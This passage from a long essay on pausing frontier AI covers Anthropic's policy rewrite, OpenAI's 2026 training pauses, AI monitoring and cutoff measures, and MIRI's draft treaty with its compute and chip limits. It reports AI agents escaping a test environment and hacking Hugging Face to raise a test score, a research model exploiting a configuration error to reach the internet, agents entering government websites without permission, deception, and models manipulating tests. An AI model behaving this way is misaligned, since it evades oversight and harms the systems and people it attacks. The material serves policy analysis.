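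Anthropic made the largest change on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and dropped the promise to stop regardless of what others did. It now separates plans it expects to carry out alone from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following by itself. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones could no longer do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

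Anthropic's policy now incorporates the argument that if one company stops, someone else will build the technology anyway. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It was reasonable to prepare for a case in which stopping would do harm, but Anthropic removed its duty to stop before such a case occurred.

Two duties to delay remain, both for "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that can automate AI research or have dramatically sped it up:

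- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every close competitor has strong safeguards.** It will delay until its own are at least as good.

If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match it, but it will not necessarily delay.

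Neither duty to delay applies in a close race against at least one careless rival, where Anthropic may pause but has not promised to. A pause would matter most in such a race if the models of racing described earlier are correct and a narrow lead tempts developers to cut precautions. The standard of evidence also makes a required delay less likely, because Anthropic must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and companies usually know little about each other's unreleased models.

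Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) defends the rewrite. Karnofsky, who gave if-then commitments their name, had joined Anthropic by then and led the rewrite, which loosened the best-known of those commitments. He writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. But he accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and says the company is responsible for that.

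Critics think this understates the change. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalls Anthropic employees saying the company would revise the policy as it learned more, but never that it would follow the policy only if every other company did the same. The commenter argues that Anthropic could have written that condition down if it had applied all along. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believe the company broke its commitments, and that some now regard any lab's safety promises as worthless. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as including a commitment to pause.

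Since 2024, Anthropic's policy had included a note that the company might lower its requirements if a rival crossed a threshold without safeguards, so close readers could have known that the promise to stop had an exception. But the company had presented that promise as the main rule.

A conditional promise can be at least as good as an unconditional one. In the game between two developers at intermediate danger, each does best by copying the other, so each needs the other to promise "we will stop if you do." Anthropic's second duty is close to such a promise. The clauses in the other two policies are less useful because they let a company relax its policy when a rival misbehaves but don't commit it to stop when a rival stops. If all three companies rely on such clauses, a single reckless developer could release all of them from their promises.

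### The stops of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work three times within about two months. It made each decision itself, and no regulator is known to have ordered any of the stops.

| Date | What stopped | Trigger | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face hack, and signs that a model called Astra had reached a Critical level of hacking ability | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
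| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | Training without internet access, under tighter security |
| Announced 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Behaviour that fell short of OpenAI's safety standard | OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November |

The August pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the pause. One was the hack of Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI's own models. Immediately after the hack, OpenAI had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. The other reason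 was preliminary evidence about Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI judged that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold.

During the two-week pause, engineers isolated risky work from the internet, attacked their own defences to find weaknesses, and extended automated monitoring. Some work stayed on hold after the pause ended, including the largest planned reinforcement learning run and many uses of Astra. OpenAI wanted to see how models behaved in smaller runs first.

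On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the most serious trigger in the company's framework. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. No earlier OpenAI model had reached this level. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards and plans for release. This is consistent with the framework, which requires a halt only until suitable safeguards exist, but OpenAI also decides what counts as suitable.

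The September pause came less than five weeks after OpenAI announced its tighter controls. The company had disclosed that AI agents were exceeding their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) traces the pause to a research model that used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This condition is a low bar as written, because any added safeguard could meet it. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), OpenAI restarted training after 11 days, once it had blocked internet access and tightened security.

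GPT-6.1 Astra was a different case, because OpenAI had already trained the model and withheld only its release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Beaumont that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Customers value persistence in an agent that does long jobs, so the company gave up something it could have sold. The Wall Street Journal also reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

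These pauses show that a leading company can stop, since OpenAI did so within days of discovering a problem. They are weaker evidence that companies will stop for long, because the two pauses lasted 25 days in total and customers could keep using existing products. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases, "but neither is stopping".

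The triggers also differed from what the written policies suggested. The August pause was caused by both a capability threshold and the Hugging Face hack, and the September pause followed a model's escape from its restrictions. In the terms used earlier, OpenAI acted mostly on "harm already observed". If-then commitments were supposed to make companies act before any harm occurred.

The August reforms included a rule for stopping individual runs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes monitoring tools designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run. The rule makes staff justify continuing a run rather than stopping it, but a fast-moving agent could still have up to an hour to do damage. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing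 frontier AI risk*, a central system could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, not counting the time needed to detect a problem and decide to halt.

Some people inside the companies doubt that these promises are enough. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. According to the report, these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

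Axios didn't establish how many employees "many" meant, so its report doesn't show what most staff think. It does raise a problem for policies that focus on release. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, but a model that staff can't control may do harm inside the company, particularly if it helps build its successor. Anthropic acknowledged that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and said it might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

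### When the tests miss something

A company can keep its promise and still fail to stop in time if its tests miss the danger. Tests that detect a dangerous capability 80% of the time will miss one dangerous model in five. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some of its tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one field, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because their techniques could not predict it with confidence. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible for the models of 2024. But weak tests underestimate what a model can do, which makes a company more likely to continue when it should stop.

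Judging whether a model is dangerous has become harder as models have improved. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It also says AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but Fortune notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found this to be an unreliable guide to a model's motives.

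Both companies have responded by relying less on single tests. Since 2024 Anthropic has required a positive argument that a model is far enough from a threshold, rather than a pass on a fixed set of questions. At OpenAI, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems for investigation. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Fortune that the company also designs training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions. These changes are improvements, but a written argument leaves more to judgment than a fixed test does, and the company still makes that judgment itself.

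OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further and calls for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear regulators rely on. A company would then have to argue that training is safe before continuing, instead of continuing until it finds danger. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that engineers did not predict.

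### Thresholds that move

Companies can also rewrite a threshold as their models approach it. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own with a "checkpoint" that required only more testing and faster preparation. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first applied that standard.

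The threshold for automated AI research has changed twice since the February 2026 rewrite. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress. If models normally improve each year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in effective compute, doubling the rate means an 81-fold increase, because two years of progress fit into one. In July Anthropic clarified that the comparison is with past progress, not with what would have happened without AI. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, but AI tools kept it at ninefold, the threshold would not be crossed, even though AI had doubled the rate.

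Anthropic's reason is that this threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, not steady progress. It calls the policy a living document and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI gave a similar reason in August for planning to rewrite its own framework. According to Axios, most of that framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were still theoretical.

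Companies should be allowed to correct bad thresholds. The NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA as evidence came in, and nobody regards that as cheating. But the NIH did not sell the products of the research it regulated. A company that saves money by raising a threshold should expect suspicion, especially when one of its models is close to that threshold. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, which lets outsiders make this criticism in detail. It also requires its board to approve the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company.

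### Judges in their own case

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development may continue. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. In both companies, the people with the power to stop work are also responsible for the company's success. They may still judge the risks honestly, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether they have.

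The companies reply that they let other people examine their work. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and shows the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. If the argument that rivals are just as dangerous plays a major role in its justification for going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. It promises an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one. In November OpenAI began its first phase of embedded assessments, which bring outside researchers into the company. Outside reviewers can expose a bad decision, but Anthropic's policy gives them no power to block one.

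The law makes these promises a little more binding. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company plans to comply with that law and the EU's AI Act. A company that breaks its promises can therefore face a penalty. But companies still decide most of what they promise, and a legal duty to follow a framework gives their lawyers a reason to keep it vague.

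### The price of stopping alone

A company that stops development loses time, money and perhaps its place in the market. OpenAI says that its new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra gave competitors an opportunity. Anthropic responded to this problem by dropping its unconditional promise to stop. In August it told Axios that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary. OpenAI said in a September 2026 statement on AI policy that safety allows progress to go further, and that it will slow or stop systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, as it has done before.

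The 2026 stops suggest that a company can pause briefly and stay competitive, since OpenAI still released a new flagship model in November. They are weak evidence about a year-long halt, which would give rivals time to produce several generations of models. OpenAI also did little to help rivals follow its example. It announced the August pause as it was ending and, according to Reuters, disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. In Fudenberg and Koh's models of racing firms, restraint spreads only if each firm learns quickly that another has stopped. A company that wants its pause to last, and others to join it, would have to announce immediately that it has stopped and what condition would end the pause, and let an outsider check both.

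## A draft treaty against superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the conditional argument into the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is any superintelligence that developers make with methods and knowledge much like today's. The book's case has four steps:

1. Developers do not write an AI's behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until it performs well in training, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers or set them by hand.
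2. Good performance in training does not guarantee the intended goals. Evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and they went on to invent sweeteners without calories.
3. A superintelligence with different goals would have reasons to get rid of people. It might want to stop them building a rival AI, or it might kill them as a side effect of using the Earth's resources for something else.
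4. It would win, and nobody would be left to try again.

Grace's doubts about the usual argument that AI would cause extinction apply here too, since an AI's goals might differ from human ones by a tolerable amount. But if the title is right, it doesn't matter who builds superintelligence. A country that stopped would protect nobody, including its own citizens, unless other countries stopped too. The case for a careful builder would also fail, because it depends on that builder's AI being less dangerous than a rival's.

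The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares runs, has drafted the worldwide treaty that this argument calls for. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. If China paused too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, so their case does not depend on the book's claim that extinction is nearly certain. But their treaty would ban training runs that many companies already do and would authorise military strikes, so someone who puts the risk at 10% has more reason than Yudkowsky to ask whether a milder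 treaty would be enough.

### Limits on training

Under Articles I and II of the draft, members promise not to develop superintelligence or let anyone in their jurisdiction do so. The draft defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so members would treat anyone who exceeded the limits without permission as trying to build it, unless the developer proved otherwise.

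Article III creates a council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, each with a veto. A technical body under the council runs the inspections and proposes changes to the limits. Article IV bases those limits on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model.

| Operations used to train a new model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Allowed, with no report |
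| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors approve in writing and the developer uses only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using those models but could add no more than 10²³ operations of training to them. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests.

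Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They instead limited the number of operations used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance. Because that number is only a rough guide to danger, they set the limit low, leaving a margin in case training methods improve.

### Registering the chips

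Article V covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to few hobbyists. Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them at registered sites that inspectors can visit. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a limit of eight comparable chips.

The number is small because even a modest cluster can exceed the training limit of 10²⁴ operations if it runs for long enough. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Sixteen chips would then need about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to reach the limit. Ten thousand chips would need 250,000 seconds, or about three days. The draft's figures of two years and 1.2 days are lower because they are based on a faster, less precise number format. On either estimate, somebody with 16 unregistered chips would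 need years to break the ban.

Members would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. That deadline looks optimistic, since an appendix to the draft allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

Article VI requires inspectors to follow new chips from the factory to a registered site, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty. Under Article VII, inspectors constantly check what the registered chips are doing. If they can't tell, the owner must switch the chips off. Otherwise the owner may keep running existing AI services, which gives countries a reason to join.

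### Limits on research

Chip limits alone would not hold AI at its present level, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware. Article VIII therefore restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, faster AI chips and ways of training a model across scattered sites. Scattered training would get around the chip register. If 63 clusters of 16 chips could work together efficiently, they would match a data centre of about 1,000 chips, which can perform 10²⁴ operations in a month.

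Members may not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal unless it makes AI more capable in general. Under Article IX, each country would punish its own offenders. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

### Inspections and violations

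Article X offers asylum to whistleblowers and lets the council order an inspection of a suspected site. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this article, gives members no right to refuse such an inspection, although no member has ever requested one. A veto would at least look suspicious, and both countries could keep using their own intelligence agencies.

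Article XI gives a member accused of cheating five days to explain itself. If there is credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence, Article XII allows members to take "Protective Actions". They should normally try sanctions and other pressure first, but may go on to sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. Other members promise not to retaliate.

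This resembles Yudkowsky's 2023 airstrike proposal but adds legal conditions. The attacker must publish its reasons, say what would make it stop, and take no territory. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but again the United States and China could each veto a finding against themselves. The conditions would therefore restrain other countries more than those two, which are the most capable of such an attack.

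### How the ban would end

Articles XIII to XV cover tests of new models, amendments and withdrawal. A country may leave after 12 months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other members could still attack it if it resumed work on superintelligence.

The treaty is legally a ban, although Scher and colleagues describe it as a postponement. It has no end date, and none of its articles sets a condition for lifting the ban. In the accompanying discussion, they suggest some conditions, including a years-long record of success in alignment research, agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. They think the halt might last for decades. Lifting it would take an amendment with the council's unanimous support, so either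 the United States or China could keep the ban in force even if scientists everywhere agreed that it was no longer needed.

They concede that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and America's technological lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They judge these drawbacks smaller than the risk of racing to build superintelligence, but do not estimate their size. They also admit that leaders who suspect a secret project might have to choose between keeping the treaty and abandoning it to build superintelligence first.

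### A limit a thousand times higher

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's long essay on the subject, describes four ways for the race to end:

- Agreement or outside force stops it.
- One side wins and stops the others.
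- The racers destroy each other's capacity to continue.
- Several racers reach superintelligence at about the same time.

A country about to win the race to superintelligence would threaten the power of its nuclear-armed rivals, so they would have a strong reason to attack first. Aguirre therefore expects any race that nobody stops to end in war or in AI taking control. Unlike the book's argument, this one gives governments a reason to stop even if a superintelligence would obey its makers.

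Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list the numerical limits in several proposals, including these two:

| | MIRI draft | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
| Training supervised above | 10²² operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Computing speed banned above | No limit | 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s |
| Hardware supervised above | 16 H100s | 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 1,000 H100s |

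Aguirre's training limit would have restricted very little when he proposed it. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, half of what Aguirre would allow. His limit would also be much easier to check, because inspectors could concentrate on very large data centres. At the speed in the worked example, 10,000 chips would need eight years to reach 10²⁷ operations.

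Aguirre's higher limit leaves less room for error, because it is safe only if a model trained with just under 10²⁷ operations is safe, and nobody has shown that. MIRI's limit is better if danger begins near the abilities of today's models. Aguirre's is better if danger begins well above them and governments would reject anything stricter.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors would have to track new chips, find hidden old ones, and check what all of them were being used for. New chips are the easiest to track. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced AI processors, ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and three companies make the special memory they need. A government that could watch these few factories could count nearly every new chip.

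Counting chips at the factory would miss those already in use and those made in any country that kept inspectors out, and China has a growing chip industry. Methods for counting chips exist, since companies keep sales records and governments already control exports, but no international body yet does the counting. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China by late 2025.

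Satellites and electricity records can help find hidden chips because the chips use so much power and produce so much heat. How well this works depends on the cluster's size. The times in this table use the speed from the worked example.

| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Approximate power | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 0.02 MW | None |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
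| 1,000 | 29 days | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 100 MW | A very large site with heavy power lines |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The sample was tiny, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the result fits what engineers know about cooling equipment. A country that tried to hide a site could probably hide a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

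Satellites can therefore miss clusters big enough to break the MIRI limit. A thousand chips would break it within a month, and in a year they could do about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, four times as many as it took to train DeepSeek-V3. Electricity records wouldn't reliably identify these clusters either, because a one-megawatt customer is ordinary and a ten-megawatt one could be a factory or a cryptocurrency mine. Inspectors would also need the local power company to hand over the records, while they can collect satellite images without anyone's permission.

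Whistleblowers can reveal sites that leave no visible trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) ranks them among the best ways to find secret projects, and suggests copying an American scheme that rewards people who report financial crime. The scheme pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could set up a similar one quickly. But a small, loyal team might have no informer, and staff in a police state would have good reason to fear for their families. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, stayed secret until 1989.

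### Checking what the chips do

Governments could send inspectors to data centres almost at once, and could draw on plenty of experience from nuclear monitoring. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world. An inspector who enters a building can easily see that it is a data centre, but can't tell by looking at the chips whether they are answering customers' questions or training a new model.

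Several technical methods could help:

- Sensors outside the chips can measure their power use and network traffic. Training usually needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables can also make large-scale training impractical.
- The owner can declare what the chips did, and inspectors can rerun a sample to see whether the results match.
- Hardware on the chip can report its own workload, or stop working if it does not receive permission to continue.

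Each method has a gap. An owner might disguise training as inference, rerunning a declared job does not detect undeclared chips, and a skilled government might tamper with a chip that reports on itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, which combine devices on and around the chips with checks on staff. If the layers fail for different reasons, a cheater would have to defeat several of them at once.

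These technical checks are much less mature than inspections or satellite monitoring. In 2024 Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that hardware able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might take only months. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. The measurements in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) came from an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. Testing one model of chip is a sensible start, but it is far from checking a data centre whose owner wants to deceive the inspectors. For now, the only dependable response to doubts about a site is to cut its power, as Article VII requires.

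### Better algorithms

Like the threshold in the 2023 letter, the draft's limits would weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, matching a model trained with 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²³ operations two years from now. Sixteen chips could perform that many in less than seven months. Four years from now, they could train an equivalent model in three weeks, and soon after that the training would take fewer than 10²² operations, too few for the draft to require a report.

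Members could respond by lowering the limits, but to keep pace they would have to cut the limit on unregistered chips from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. By the fourth year, a good gaming computer would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

One country could also block tighter limits. The head of the technical body may lower a limit in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and any council member can veto it.

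The treaty relies mainly on its research ban to counter this, so how long the treaty could last depends heavily on how well the ban works. At the current rate, methods improve a hundredfold in just over four years, which is enough to use up the whole gap between 10²⁴ and 10²². If the ban halved that rate, the gap would last about eight years. To make it last 30 years, the ban would have to slow progress by about 86%. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but he calls this speculative, and progress might fall by less than effort does.

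Sudden advances are harder to guard against. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven in one step, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. Another invention like that could make the limits too loose before anyone could tighten them.

### Research and free speech

Stopping research means restricting what people may study, teach and publish. Scher and colleagues call this controversial and "normally a bad idea", but they defend it as necessary and try to keep it narrow. They cite as precedent a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even outside government. Courts have not settled whether that law is constitutional, because the government dropped the case most likely to test it, against a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works.

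They also cite American export controls on encryption, which should worry them more. Those controls did not stop strong encryption from spreading, and in 2000 a federal appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that the US Constitution's free speech protection covers computer source code. The protection is not absolute, but a ban on publishing training methods would certainly face a court challenge.

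The ban would also be hard to enforce, since new ideas often need little hardware. In a study of the technical advances behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, Peter Barnett, one of the draft's authors, found that developers had made about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide, so a chip register would not detect such work. But many ideas that succeed in small tests fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually need a large cluster to find out which of its ideas worked. If it used a registered cluster, inspectors could recognise an unfamiliar method in the training code. This makes the list of approved methods in Article IV one of the draft's better provisions, though it doesn't help if the group has its own large cluster.

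Some enforcement is plausible because few people are involved in the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Most of them would probably obey the law, and investors would stop paying for illegal research. The ban would do less to stop a government that wanted the research done.

### Secret state projects

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a research ban. The draft relies on large projects needing many people and chips, which sales records, foreign spies or whistleblowers may reveal. That is a reasonable defence against a project with 100,000 chips but a poor one against 1,000 chips on a military base.

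The draft also makes an exception that could help a state cheat. Intelligence agencies and armed forces may not want foreign inspectors near their computers, so Article VII allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to sign without such an exception, but a state that wanted to hide a project would naturally choose one of those sites. Reduced access would be much safer if the automated checks worked well, but they are the least mature part of the system.

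AI that can do AI research would make secret projects harder to detect. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, it was not obvious to them that existing models could do much to advance AI research. In 2026 Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of that research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but hardly any scientists, so there would be fewer people to interview and fewer who might report it.

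### A surveillance state?

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs at a New York Times conference on 18 November 2026. He would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and let companies keep selling access to existing models. Hendrycks said that he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was needed (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

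This is an exaggeration for the pause that Hendrycks described, at least at first. Only large data centres can do the largest training runs. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. That was probably too low, and companies have built many more since. But the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities without watching the general public.

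Hodak's warning fits the MIRI draft much better. Scher lists 28 measures for checking a research ban, including monitoring software on researchers' work computers, workplaces without personal phones, lie detectors and undercover operations. Another is automated screening of everything people type into AI models and all of the models' replies. AI companies already screen for some kinds of misuse, but under this measure they would have to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening was complete. Scher warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression, and nothing in the draft would reliably stop them.

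Scher and colleagues answer that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. That danger is serious, but it arises only if somebody solves the alignment problem in time, which they think is unlikely. For anyone who agrees, the stronger reply is that even heavy surveillance is better than extinction. People who think disaster is unlikely have much less reason to accept such surveillance.

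The amount of surveillance a halt requires also depends on when it begins. If governments stop training before models can do AI research by themselves, inspectors mainly have to watch for new training runs. If they stop later, inspectors must also monitor how people use existing models, including copies that run on a small number of chips.

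## The 2026 proposals to slow American AI companies

In 2026, people at AI companies began asking for a way to slow down. Their proposals are much milder than the MIRI treaty and start with American companies, which the US government could regulate without waiting for China. The most detailed proposals come from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control it, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort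 to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, which is close to what Carlsmith calls building the brakes. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Two disclosures that summer had made the danger seem more immediate. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic revealed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and called for a coordinated way to pause. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and at least one other company to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

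Unlike most signatories of the 2023 letter, these people had frontier research of their own to give up. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. About 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed on the first day, according to estimates Mowshowitz quotes, which use rough staff numbers from LinkedIn. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, later gave the total number of signatories as 1,324.

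OpenAI and Anthropic, where some of the signatories worked, both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option to pause later, with a neutral party checking that every company complied.

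Nate Soares of MIRI thought the signatories had played down the danger. They opened by writing that AI could help create a dramatically better future, "but that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that engineers with such doubts about a bridge would not begin by praising the commute. Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was weak but thought the letter had to be vague to get so many signatures. That seems right for a request to prepare, since people can agree to develop the means to slow AI without agreeing on when to use them. But the letter therefore has no trigger for a slowdown, and somebody would have to negotiate one later, probably in a hurry.

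### Two reasons and three steps

On 12 September Amodei went further than the letter he had signed, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow improvements to their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons for changing his mind.

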